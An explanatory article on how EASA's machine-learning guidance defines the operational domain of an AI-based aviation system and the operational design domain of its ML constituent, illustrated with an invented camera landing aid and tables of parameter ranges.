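# Operational domain and operational design domain in aviation guidance for machine learning

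## Aircraft systems, machine-learning constituents and the guidance documents

In aviation guidance for machine learning, the operational domain and the operational design domain are written statements of the conditions under which a system should work, such as the weather, the light, the type of runway and the state of a camera lens. The operational domain covers the whole system, while the operational design domain covers only the part that holds the trained model, in finer detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the European Union, expects applicants for approval to write both. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* explains how, and the second issue (2024) is the main text on the subject. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a similar industry standard.

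An invented example is a landing aid for a small aeroplane. A forward-facing camera takes images during the approach, and a neural network trained on pictures of runways finds the corners of the runway in each image. Ordinary software then calculates how far the aeroplane is from the correct approach path, and a display shows this to the pilot, who flies the aeroplane. The example is similar to one of the use cases in the concept paper, a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean.

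### From aircraft to item

Aircraft engineers divide a design into levels. The aircraft has functions, such as guiding the pilot to the runway. Systems perform these functions, and each system consists of items, which are individual pieces of software or electronic hardware. Engineers derive the requirements at each level from those at the level above. "The aeroplane shall help the pilot to hold the approach path" becomes a system requirement that specifies numerically how accurate the displayed guidance must be and how quickly a fault must show. At item level, it becomes precise enough for a programmer to turn into code. Engineers check at every step that the lower requirements together satisfy the higher one. Once they have built the parts, they test the items, then the systems, then the aircraft.

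The meaning of "system" depends on the branch of aviation. For airborne equipment, EASA refers to ARP4761, SAE's standard for safety assessment, which defines a system as a combination of inter-related items that performs a specific function. The pilot who reads the landing aid is therefore not part of the system. European law on air traffic management also includes procedures and people, so an air traffic controller is part of the "functional system". An applicant has to decide first what the system includes, because the operational domain describes the conditions for everything in it.

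EASA adds a level between system and item for machine learning, called the AI/ML constituent (hereafter the ML constituent). It is a bounded group of hardware or software items that together support one function. At least one item contains a trained model, and the group also includes the conventional processing needed before and after the model. In the landing aid, the ML constituent comprises the software that crops and rescales each image, the network with the processor it runs on, and the software that turns the network's raw output into corner positions. The camera, the path calculation and the display are conventional parts outside the ML constituent, and together with it they make up the AI-based system.

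EASA writes its expectations as numbered objectives. Many of them come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept. Under objective DA-02, the applicant records the safety, information security, functional, operational and interface requirements that the ML constituent inherits from the system above it. The operational requirements already include monitoring whether inputs remain inside the constituent's domain. The applicant then defines that domain under objective DA-03.

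### Development assurance and its levels

Nobody can test a complex system in every state it might reach. Aviation authorities therefore examine how the developer worked as well as the finished system. This approach, called development assurance, relies on planned, systematic work to give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

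The development assurance level, or DAL, determines how much of this work a developer must do. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, B where it would be hazardous, C where it would be major, D where it would be minor, and E where it would have no effect on safety. A higher level adds objectives and requires more independent checking and more thorough testing of the code.

The assurance level also depends on the category of aircraft. In EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a working group on lower-risk applications gives the extremes. A function whose failure would be catastrophic gets level A on a large passenger aircraft, but may need no more than level C on many small general-aviation aeroplanes.

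For machine learning, that gap can decide whether a project is possible. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, only where the ML constituent contains no item at level A or B. Unsupervised learning, which works without such answers, can be used at no higher than level D. EASA also doesn't allow the level to be reduced for items inside the ML constituent, although developers of conventional systems can sometimes get a reduction by having independent items back each other up. These limits exist because experience is lacking, and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels have no anticipated means of compliance yet. The landing aid could therefore be acceptable at level C on a small aeroplane, but not for now on an airliner if its failure there could be catastrophic.

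### Why a trained model breaks the chain

The existing standards assume that a person wrote the design. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration by the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, lists these assumptions: engineers work from explicit requirements and models, people design software and hardware so that other people can follow it, and source code traces back to functional requirements. An auditor can therefore check which requirement a line of code serves. An auditor cannot do this for a numerical weight in the landing aid's network, because a learning algorithm set its value while reducing errors on thousands of pictures. This gap was the committee's first subject. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page "statement of concerns", sets out what a new standard would have to provide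 before machine learning could go into safety-critical airborne and ground systems.

The difficulty with the systems at issue here comes from how their design was produced, and it shows up with images that nobody has tried. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, ascribes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in its scope statement, which is misleading for these systems. EASA limits its second issue to models that stop learning before approval, and a network that no longer changes should give the same output whenever it receives the same image. The committee's own presentation treats a model in service as software that is either both correct and qualified or neither.

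For ordinary software, detailed requirements specify what the code must do and the circumstances in which it must do it. No one can write out the detailed requirement for recognising a runway, which is why a network is needed, so example images with the corners marked take its place. Someone still has to choose those images. If they were all taken on summer afternoons, they amount to a requirement to work on summer afternoons, whether or not anyone intended that.

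The developer uses the written operating conditions to decide what data to collect, and the authority can check the collected data against them. EASA therefore calls a correct and complete definition of the ML constituent's domain a prerequisite for data sets of adequate quality. The domain defines only where the model has to work. The performance requirements set how accurate it must be there, and what counts as a right answer depends on whoever labels the images.

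The term "operational design domain" came from road-vehicle automation, where SAE's classification of driving automation, J3016, made it standard. Road regulators also use the term. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* discusses a rule that bars autonomous heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach their operational design domain. In road-vehicle automation, the term describes the automated driving system, whereas EASA uses it only for the ML constituent and uses "operational domain" for the system that contains the constituent. EASA notes that aviation recorded operating conditions before either term came into use, though less formally than machine learning requires.

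### Three data sets and a W

The landing aid's network is trained by supervised learning. Each training image is labelled with the true positions of the runway corners. A cost function measures the difference between the network's output and the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that difference.

Developers split their labelled images into three sets. The algorithm sets the model's parameters from the training data. The team uses the validation data during development to compare versions of the model and choose between settings. It uses the test data only after making those choices, to estimate how well the model performs on new images. If neighbouring frames from a single approach end up in both the training and test sets, the test mostly measures how well the model has memorised its training images. In aerospace, "validation" instead means checking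 that requirements are correct and complete.

Learning assurance is EASA's extension of development assurance to data-driven learning. It consists of planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. As a result, the ML constituent must satisfy its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also be robust and generalise, that is, perform adequately on operational data it did not learn from. EASA wants the robustness to hold in all foreseeable conditions.

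Engineers usually draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to detailed design and back up through integration and testing. EASA draws learning assurance as a W. The first descent runs from the requirements for the ML constituent, including its operational design domain, through data management to training, and the first rise ends with a check of the trained model. In the second descent, developers convert that model into software or hardware that can run on the aircraft. In the second rise, they verify the converted model and finish with a check against the original requirements. The W separates the two rounds of checks because conversion can change a model's behaviour, so a good result on the developer's computers does not show how the model will perform on the aircraft's processor.

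A dotted line in EASA's W-shaped diagram separates traditional development assurance, which continues to apply above the line, from the processes adapted to learning below it. The conventional parts of the system, such as the landing aid's display, go through their own V cycle in parallel. EASA also expects the processes in the lower part of the W to be iterative. If training results are disappointing, a team may go back to collect more data or revise the definition of the domain.

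### The documents in December 2026

As of December 2026, none of the texts that set out these two domains for aviation is binding. The three important ones are EASA's concept paper, EASA's proposal for rules based on that paper, and the joint industry standard, which is still a draft.

Issue 01 of the concept paper, from December 2021, covered Level 1 applications, such as the landing aid, in which the system assists a human who decides and acts. Issue 02, released on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), added Level 2, where the system can select and carry out actions while a human keeps full oversight and can override it. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, "advanced automation", including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still labels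 the text "Proposed".

Issue 02 is therefore the version to work from. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance, and does not guarantee that following it will lead to approval. An applicant would still be unwise to ignore it, because EASA may bring the material into a project through a Certification Review Item, a formal record of how EASA and the applicant will deal with a point that needs special attention.

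Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is a step towards law. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). In the notice, EASA proposes detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that respond to the European Union's AI Act, specifically its requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA plans a second notice in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

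The comment period closed in March 2026. Six months later, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and no response appears to have been published since. Adopting the first notice would produce mostly soft law. Its accompanying acceptable means of compliance show one way to satisfy a rule, but applicants may propose another. Firmer obligations would have to come from the regulations themselves. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 02 as the basis for the work and lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on initial airworthiness, air operations, air traffic management and aerodromes.

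SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 are writing the industry standard together, so it has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Its planned publication date has changed several times. An older version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026 and had about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot to work through. The annual report gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

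The delay also matters to EASA, which refers to the draft in NPA 2025-07 and, under objective DA-03, looks to industry standards to define the ML constituent's domain parameters. EUROCAE reports that WG-114 wants authorities to recognise the finished standard as a means of compliance. Until an authority does so, an applicant who follows the standard will still have to persuade that authority on each project that the standard is adequate.

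## The operational domain of the system

EASA defines the operational domain (hereafter the system OD) as the operating conditions in which an AI-based system is "specifically designed to function as intended". These conditions must be consistent with the concept of operations (ConOps), which describes the system's users, tasks, scenarios and limits. Because the definition depends on what the system is designed for, a successful flight in worse weather does not extend the system OD. Bright sunlight that makes the landing aid's display unreadable limits the system OD even when the neural network detects the runway perfectly.

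The applicant writes the system OD under objective CO-04, as part of the ConOps. Two earlier objectives provide some of the groundwork. Under CO-01, the applicant lists the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training. Under CO-02, the applicant lists each user's goals and high-level tasks when using the system. The anticipated means of compliance for CO-04 lists what the ConOps should contain but gives no method for producing it. The contents are operational scenarios from the user's perspective, the division of tasks between user and system, how the two interact, the OD itself, and any known risks and limitations.

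### From the pilot's task to a list of conditions

For the invented landing aid, the end user is a single pilot who flies by visual reference and is trained to use the display. The high-level task is to fly the final approach with the aid's guidance and decide whether to land or go around. EASA wants tasks described at this level, where the human and the system interact, rather than at the level of finding a runway corner.

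The next step is to define scenarios, which EASA describes as sequences of actions, in a given environment, that follow a triggering event and serve a task. In one possible scenario for the landing aid, a pilot turns towards an asphalt runway twenty minutes after sunset, the guidance appears, and the pilot follows it down to the landing. An engineer can then identify the circumstances that could have been different and would have mattered, such as the light, the visibility, the runway's surface and length, and the angle of the approach. Each becomes an operating parameter, a condition that the applicant can measure or describe. A second scenario with wind from the side adds crosswind to the list.

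EASA also expects scenarios for degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as it should. For example, if spray covers the camera lens 2 km from the runway and the guidance disappears, the pilot has to finish the approach by eye. This is a reason to set a visibility limit even if the network could find the corners through thick haze, because a pilot who lost the guidance there would struggle to see the runway.

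The resulting system OD has six parameters. All the figures are invented.

| Operating parameter | Permitted range | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 5 km | The pilot can finish the approach by eye |
| Time of day | Day and civil twilight | The ConOps excludes night flying, and in aviation night begins when civil twilight ends |
| Glide path | 3.0 to 3.5 degrees | The chosen airfields have approach paths in this range |
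| Crosswind | Up to 15 knots | Pilots in the scenarios land in winds up to this strength |
| Runway surface | Hard | Grass strips often lack sharp edges and corners |
| Runway length | At least 1,200 m | The aeroplane can stop with a margin |

The Daedalean system in EASA's use case serves general aviation aircraft landing on hard runways, in daytime and in weather good enough for visual flight. EASA lists the main parameters of the system's OD as altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, but gives no ranges for them. The first four concern the aeroplane's position, which the table above hardly covers. The glide path of 3.0 to 3.5 degrees is the path the pilot should fly, but a landing aid is most useful when the aeroplane is off that path.

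A real applicant would therefore add ranges for position and attitude. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) does this for a similar system, but calls the result a "system-level ODD". This ODD covers aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, at a vertical angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees to either side. It also limits pitch, roll and yaw, where yaw is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway's direction.

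Cappi and colleagues also mention temperature, precipitation, sensor noise, runway slope and fixed obstacles, and remark that with enough detail the list could be infinite. They say developers usually keep the problem manageable by restricting the system to a subset of the situations a human could handle. Choosing that subset takes people who know the operation well. Under objective CO-05, EASA expects applicants to involve representatives of the end users from planning through to approval, and to document how their input was used. A pilot might point out, for example, that one of the chosen airfields has a runway facing into the setting sun.

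### Ranges that depend on one another

EASA notes that the range of one operating parameter may depend on the value of another, and expects the OD to account for this where appropriate.

Altitude and distance are a simple example of parameters that depend on each other. On a straight approach path, the aeroplane's height above the touchdown point is its distance from that point multiplied by the tangent of the path angle. At 5 km, a 3.0-degree path gives a height of 262 m and a 3.5-degree path gives 306 m. At 1 km, the heights are 52 m and 61 m. If an applicant wrote "height 50 to 310 m" and "distance 1 to 5 km" as independent ranges, they would include an aeroplane 50 m above the ground and 5 km from the runway, which is far below the approach path and probably about to hit an obstacle. The developer would then have to collect images for a situation in which nobody should be using the aid.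 Making the height range depend on distance avoids this problem, but the range must still be wide enough to include the errors the aid is meant to correct.

The opposite danger is leaving out a combination of conditions that pilots will meet. To stay on the runway's extended centreline in a crosswind, a pilot points the nose into the wind, at an angle whose sine is the crosswind divided by the airspeed. In a 15-knot crosswind, that angle is 9.6 degrees for an aeroplane approaching at 90 knots and 12.4 degrees for one approaching at 70 knots. Cappi and colleagues allow 10 degrees of yaw. That would be ample for an airliner, which approaches much faster, but a small aeroplane at 70 knots would exceed the yaw limit while staying within the crosswind limit. The landing aid's developer can't simply copy the yaw range from another type of aircraft, because the yaw needed depends on both crosswind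 and airspeed.

### How the domain differs from its neighbours

The ConOps contains the system OD and is easily confused with it. "The pilot keeps looking outside during the approach" belongs in the ConOps but not in the OD, because it describes a task rather than an operating condition. The OD depends on how the system is used. If the manufacturer later connected the landing aid to an autopilot, the weather and the runways would be the same, but the degraded scenario with the spray-covered lens would be very different, and the applicant would have to reconsider the 5 km visibility limit.

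The second related concept comes from an existing rule, CS 25.1309 in EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, which refers to "the aeroplane operating and environmental conditions". EASA cites this rule as a precedent for the OD. Small aeroplanes have their own equivalent specifications. The rule's conditions apply to the whole aeroplane, whereas the system OD applies to one system on board and may be narrower. The small aeroplane in the example may be approved to fly at night and land on grass, while the OD of its landing aid includes neither. The applicant then has to record the difference as an operating limitation, so that the pilot knows when not to use the aid.

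A camera also changes what counts as an environmental condition. Equipment makers have long tested their products against heat, humidity and vibration, which can damage a device or make it malfunction. Fog can make a camera's images useless even though the camera is undamaged and working normally.

The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aeroplane can safely fly. It does not cover what the camera can see, so an aeroplane on a steady approach in dense fog may be well within its flight envelope but far outside the landing aid's OD. Still, the envelope is the existing aviation concept closest in form to an OD, because it consists of numerical ranges that depend on one another. The permitted speed, for example, changes with altitude. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses a flight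 envelope as its illustration partly because of this form, which suits the paper's method of building the domain from parameters and categories of data. Developers of self-driving cars build it from scenarios instead.

### Why existing practice is not formal enough

EASA considers aviation's existing records of operating conditions too informal for machine learning. A pilot can use an instruction such as "daytime, in good weather". Its vagueness also does little harm to conventional software, because the formula that turns runway corners into a flight path works the same way in June and in December. A trained model, however, depends on examples, and developers cannot count how many images a data set needs, or has, for "good weather".

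*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes a case study using LARD, a public collection of runway images. The study defined the system-level domain as an approach cone like that of Cappi and colleagues, combined with clear daylight and no adverse weather. To count the images inside the domain, the researchers used the cone alone. They found that 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64 per cent, were inside it, and they removed the others before training. The cone has numerical limits, so a computer can sort thousands of images by it. Sorting images by "no adverse weather" in the same way would first require a figure for visibility or rainfall.

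A numerical limit can still be ambiguous. The landing aid's limit of 5 km might refer to the visibility reported by the airfield, measured near the ground, or to how far the pilot can see from the cockpit. In haze with a low sun ahead, the distance the pilot can see may be much shorter. A formal OD therefore needs a range and a measurement rule for each parameter, and the developer has to apply the same rule when labelling the images.

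### Snow, rain and a failed engine

An approach to a runway covered in fresh snow can meet every limit in the table, for example on a clear, calm afternoon with a 1,500 m asphalt runway, a 3-degree approach path and 10 km visibility. But the snow hides the edges and markings that the network uses to find the runway corners. The approach is inside the system OD according to the listed ranges, but outside it under EASA's definition unless the aid was designed to work with snow.

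At the level of the ML constituent, EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that lies inside the domain described by its existing parameters but would lie outside if the applicant had included a missing parameter. The same reasoning applies to the whole system. Here the missing parameter is the state of the runway surface, for which the applicant could permit "dry" and "wet" and exclude "snow-covered". This parameter suits a system OD because aerodromes already assess and report runway surface conditions, so the pilot can check it before starting the approach.

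Engineers often discover such gaps only when they start designing the ML constituent. Cappi and colleagues found that their runway detector would struggle to choose between parallel runways. They restricted the domain to approaches with only one runway in the approach cone, and required that runway to be fully visible and have the usual threshold stripes. They point out that such restrictions have to be taken back to the system level and negotiated, because an airline that uses airports with parallel runways may not accept them.

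The aeroplane's approval allows flight in rain, but the landing aid's OD doesn't mention it. On a day with steady rain and 6 km of visibility, the pilot could take the omission to mean that the aid can be used in rain, while the developer may never have considered rain. EASA's means of compliance supports the pilot's reading, because in airworthiness the system should perform as intended under the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions, which include rain. An applicant who leaves a parameter out of the OD has in effect accepted its whole permitted range and will need data that covers it. The same applies to snow if the aeroplane is permitted to land on it.

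It is safer to write exclusions down. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for. Applicants are more likely to mention rain when answering the second question. However, some conditions will always be missing from the list. Cappi and colleagues cite ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard that separates the domain a designer writes down from the real-world conditions a vehicle may meet. They regard those real-world conditions as impossible to specify, which is one reason the system also needs protection for when it leaves its domain.

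Emergencies are harder to leave out, because everyone can foresee them. EASA explains "foreseeable conditions" with a definition from AMC 25-11, its guidance on cockpit displays. The definition covers normal, non-normal and emergency conditions. Suppose the small aeroplane's only engine fails. If it glides nine metres forward for every metre of height it loses, it descends at 6.3 degrees, far steeper than the 3.5 degrees the OD permits. The OD may still be correct, because AMC 25-11 ties the foreseeable conditions to the system's intended function, and the applicant may decide that the aid is meant only for approaches with a working engine. But the ConOps still needs a scenario for the glide. Without one, the display could show the aeroplane as much too high, and a pilot who corrected for that would lose the height needed to reach the runway.

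## The operational design domain of the machine-learning constituent

The system OD specifies when the pilot can use the landing aid, but it is too coarse for the developer who has to collect images for the neural network. For example, "day and civil twilight" does not specify how dark an image may be, and no parameter covers a dirty lens. EASA gives this difference in level of detail as its reason for a second domain, which developers use to select, collect and prepare data, and later to monitor incoming data during operation.

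The second domain is the operational design domain of the ML constituent (the constituent ODD). EASA defines it as the operating conditions for which the applicant specifically designed the ML constituent, a wording adapted from SAE's J3016. EASA describes the domain as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and adds that the ranges may depend on one another, as in the system OD.

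The distribution shows how often each value in the range occurs. Suppose visibility at two airfields ranges from 8 to 40 km over a year. At one, haze brings the visibility below 10 km on most mornings, while at the other this happens on five days a year. A data set that suits one airfield would be a poor match for the other, even though their ranges are identical.

EASA also writes that the constituent will "only operate nominally" while conditions satisfy the ODD. Outside the constituent ODD, the network still returns corner positions for any image of the right size, including a picture of a cloud, but it was not designed to return correct ones.

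### From the system's limits to the network's limits

Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the constituent ODD and traces them to the corresponding parameters of the system OD, where these exist. Tracing means recording the link, so that an engineer who changes the system's permitted visibility knows which limit on the network to reconsider. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify the tools or processes for this work. The table shows one possible result for the landing aid, again with invented figures.

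| Operating parameter | System OD | Constituent ODD | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 5 km | At least 8 km | Narrower |
| Distance to the runway threshold | No stated limit | From 0.3 km up to 5 km or half the visibility, whichever is less | New limit, dependent on visibility |
| Glide path | 3.0 to 3.5 degrees | 2.5 to 4.5 degrees | Wider |
| Image brightness | None | Average pixel value of 40 to 215, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) | Sensor parameter |
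| Image blur | None | A sharp edge spreads over at most 3 pixels | Sensor parameter |
| Time of day, crosswind, runway surface, runway length | As in the previous section | The same | Unchanged |

Brightness and blur describe the camera's image rather than the weather or the airfield. EASA expects developers to add such parameters and mentions a camera's brightness and contrast, blur caused by vibration, and a microphone's sensitivity. For the landing aid, the developer measures brightness and blur in the image as it enters the ML constituent, before any software crops or rescales it.

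The blur limit has to be strict because a distant runway appears small in the image. With a camera that has 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a runway 30 m wide at a distance of 5 km appears about 10 pixels wide. Blur that spreads an edge over 3 pixels is enough to make the corners hard to locate.

Inspection of factory welds is a simpler case. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, the research programme Confiance.AI had a model for detecting defects in images of welds. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and the displacement of the workpiece (5 mm). A factory can stay within such limits by fixing its camera and lamps in place, but an aeroplane's operator cannot control the light outside.

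#### Why the visibility limit is narrower

EASA allows the ranges in the constituent ODD to be narrower than those in the system OD, and gives stricter weather limits as its example. The purpose is to confine the design to the part of the OD where the model performs as required. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, and gives two possible reasons for narrowing its domain. Either the data cover part of the input range too thinly, or the model behaves poorly there. An applicant should find out which reason applies, because more flights can fix a shortage of data, whereas poor performance despite plenty of data may call for a different camera or network.

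For the landing aid, the way haze reduces contrast helps to separate the two. In uniform haze, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5 per cent of its contrast. At half that distance, the object keeps 22 per cent, the square root of 0.05. The constituent ODD therefore stops at half the visibility.

The 8 km visibility limit in this example is due to scarce data rather than low contrast. With 6 km visibility, a runway 2 km away keeps 37 per cent of its contrast, more than the 22 per cent the constituent ODD allows at 4 km when visibility is 8 km. But few of the developer's flights took place in visibility below 8 km, and the network often misses the runway corners in those conditions. A later version trained on more hazy approaches might justify a lower limit.

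#### Dependent ranges

The constituent ODD begins 4 km from the threshold when visibility is 8 km, and 5 km from it when visibility is 10 km or more. An aeroplane flying at 90 knots in still air takes 102 seconds to fly from 5 km to 0.3 km, and 80 seconds from 4 km, so the pilot gets about 20 seconds less guidance in 8 km visibility. Closer than 0.3 km, the runway's near corners begin to leave the bottom of the image.

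Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, separate deterministic relations between parameters from stochastic ones. The aeroplane's height has a deterministic relation to distance and angle, which together fix it exactly. The relation between brightness and time of day is stochastic. Images tend to get darker after sunset, but the amount depends on the clouds, the runway's direction and the camera's exposure. No formula gives the permitted brightness for each minute of twilight, so the developer has to use recorded flights to describe the relation as a distribution.

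The helicopter model has no dependent ranges. It receives 25 successive readings of its 14 parameters, taken twice a second, for a total of 350 numbers. Each parameter has one lower and one upper bound for all 25 readings. A few lines of code can check these bounds, but they also admit a recording in which a parameter jumps from its lowest to its highest value in half a second, which a real helicopter might never produce.

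#### Why the glide path range is wider

EASA treats a wider range as an exception, permitted for one or a few parameters to improve the model's performance. A model is often least accurate at the edges of its training data, where there are examples on only one side. Training on images from 2.5 to 4.5 degrees moves those edges away from the angles at which pilots will use the aid.

The landing aid has to work even when the aeroplane is off the published path, for example at 2.7 degrees on a 3-degree approach. The applicant therefore has to state which angle each range refers to, or the trace between the two ranges will link different quantities that have the same name.

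Crosswind needs similar care because the network cannot detect wind, only the angle between the aeroplane's nose and the runway. A fuller version of the table would replace crosswind with a range for that angle and still trace it back to the system's crosswind limit.

#### Parameters defined by meaning

The helicopter model's inputs are a few hundred numbers, each with its own limits. Setting limits on each input does not work for camera images. A 2,000 by 1,500 image has 3 million pixels, and any of them may legitimately be dark or bright, so a range for each pixel would exclude almost nothing. EASA therefore notes that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic approach", which means defining them by what the image shows.

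"Hard runway surface" is such a parameter. The developer has to define it in words, for example as asphalt or concrete, and add example images for doubtful cases, such as old asphalt with grass growing through the cracks. Without these, two people labelling the same image could disagree about whether it belongs in the domain.

#### When to stop revising

Developers rarely get the constituent ODD right on the first attempt. EASA suggests that they could stop revising it once the model or the ML constituent meets certain performance requirements. This rule is weak on its own because a team can meet a performance requirement by shrinking the domain.

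Suppose the landing aid's team starts with the system's minimum visibility of 5 km and tests the network on 1,000 validation images. The network misses the corners in 40 of them, and 35 of these failures are among the 200 images with visibility below 8 km. If the team raises the minimum to 8 km, 5 failures remain in 800 images. The failure rate drops from 4 per cent to 0.6 per cent, although the network is unchanged. The new limit may be sensible, but the pilot can no longer use the aid when visibility is between 5 and 8 km. A better stopping rule would also state the smallest domain that is still useful to the pilot. The team should set the boundary before it looks at the test data, since otherwise it could choose a boundary that excludes the failures it finds there.

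EASA expects even more rounds of revision for unsupervised learning. Labelled images let a developer see where errors cluster and check what the affected images have in common. Without labels, there are no known errors to sort, so the developer has less information for identifying parameters.

### Two sets in different spaces

Geometrically, the system OD is a set of points in a space with one axis for each system parameter, such as visibility, distance and glide path. Distance has an axis even though the system OD does not limit it. The constituent ODD is a set of points in a larger space, which has the same axes plus two more, for brightness and blur.

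Comparing the sets requires projection, which removes the extra axes. Let s be a combination of system conditions and z a combination of brightness and blur. The projected ODD contains every s for which (s, z) lies inside the constituent ODD for at least one z. Comparing the projected ODD with the system OD gives a region they share, a region only in the OD, and a region only in the projected ODD.

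The four approaches in the next table all take place by day, in light wind, on a 1,500 m asphalt runway, with the aeroplane exactly on the published path.

| Approach | Visibility | Distance | Glide path | Brightness | Blur | Region after projection | Inside the constituent ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 12 km | 3 km | 3.0° | 130 | 1 pixel | Shared | Yes |
| Haze | 6 km | 2 km | 3.2° | 150 | 1 pixel | OD only | No |
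| Steep path | 12 km | 3 km | 4.0° | 130 | 1 pixel | ODD only | Yes |
| Spray on the lens | 12 km | 3 km | 3.0° | 130 | 7 pixels | Shared | No |

On an approach in clear air, both the system and its network should work. For haze, the applicant has declared that the system functions as intended in visibility down to 5 km, but the network's domain ends at 8 km. Whether this is a contradiction depends on the ConOps. If the ConOps provides for the guidance to disappear and the pilot to continue by eye, a blank display in 6 km visibility is intended behaviour. If it specifies guidance on every permitted approach, the applicant has to raise the system's minimum visibility to 8 km, improve the network or add another source of guidance.

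The steep path is at an airfield outside the chosen group, perhaps one with a hill under the approach. The network should still find the corners, since 4.0 degrees is well within its range. But nobody has designed the rest of the system for such a path, and the display may show a correct approach as too high. A function that checks only the constituent ODD would raise no alarm, so the system OD limits need a separate safeguard, even if it is only an instruction to the pilot.

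With the spray, the aeroplane, the weather and the runway are the same as in the clear-air approach, so the aircraft is still in the system OD and in the shared region. But a few drops of water have put the image outside the constituent ODD. The projection does not capture this change, so "in the shared region" means only that the network would be within its domain if the image were good enough.

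In twilight, this problem can occur on every flight. Both domains permit civil twilight, and the constituent ODD permits an average brightness of 40 or more. The projected ODD includes the last minutes of twilight because it treats these two ranges separately. But if the average brightness of the camera's images is always below 40 by then, no real approach at that time is inside the constituent ODD. The applicant would have to compare the ranges with recorded images to discover that the aid never works in those minutes, even though the documents permit its use.

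The landing aid's ODD is narrower than the system OD in visibility but not in glide path, although engineers often describe the ODD as the narrower of the two domains. Brightness and blur cannot be compared this way because they have no counterpart in the system OD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* likewise notes, in the context of monitoring, that boundaries drawn at system level do not always coincide with the boundaries in the data that matter to a model.

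When parameter ranges depend on each other, checking each value separately can also miss a violation. With 9 km visibility and the runway 4.8 km away, the visibility is above the 8 km minimum and the distance is below the 5 km maximum. The approach is still outside the constituent ODD because the distance exceeds half the visibility, which is 4.5 km.

### What experts can and cannot confirm

Under Objective DA-07, the applicant should validate these requirements, which in aerospace means checking that they are correct and complete. EASA considers traditional system development methods adequate for this. For the constituent ODD, it expects a review by people who know the affected system's architecture and people who develop the ML constituent. They examine the operating parameters, including semantic ones such as weather or the period of the year, along with their ranges and interdependencies.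 They also check that both domains are consistent with the constituent's intended function.

EASA mentions distributions in its definition of the ODD but not in its description of the review. Reviewers who followed that description exactly could approve the landing aid's visibility range without asking how often haze occurs.

Reviewers can easily find some errors by comparing the constituent ODD with the functional requirements. Suppose one requirement is that the network must find the corners from 5 km onwards on every permitted approach. This conflicts with the constituent ODD, which begins only at 4 km in 8 km visibility. Finding other errors takes experience. An engineer who has installed cameras on small aeroplanes may know that the engine shakes them hardest at approach power. A developer of the network may know that blur affects it much more at dusk than at noon, in which case the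 blur limit should depend on brightness.

The parameter list is complete if no omitted condition could push performance below the requirement while every listed parameter stays within its range. Reviewers can show that the list is incomplete by naming one such condition, for example fresh snow, but failing to think of one does not prove that the list is complete. Agreement among ten experts is better evidence than one expert's opinion, but ten experts who have all spent their careers in a warm climate may all overlook snow.

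Reviewers also tend to ask what would confuse a person, so they can overlook conditions that are difficult only for the network. For example, they would probably consider a newly resurfaced runway the easiest case because its asphalt is clean. But a network might fail there if it relies on a detail that pilots hardly notice, such as the dark rubber marks where aeroplanes touch down.

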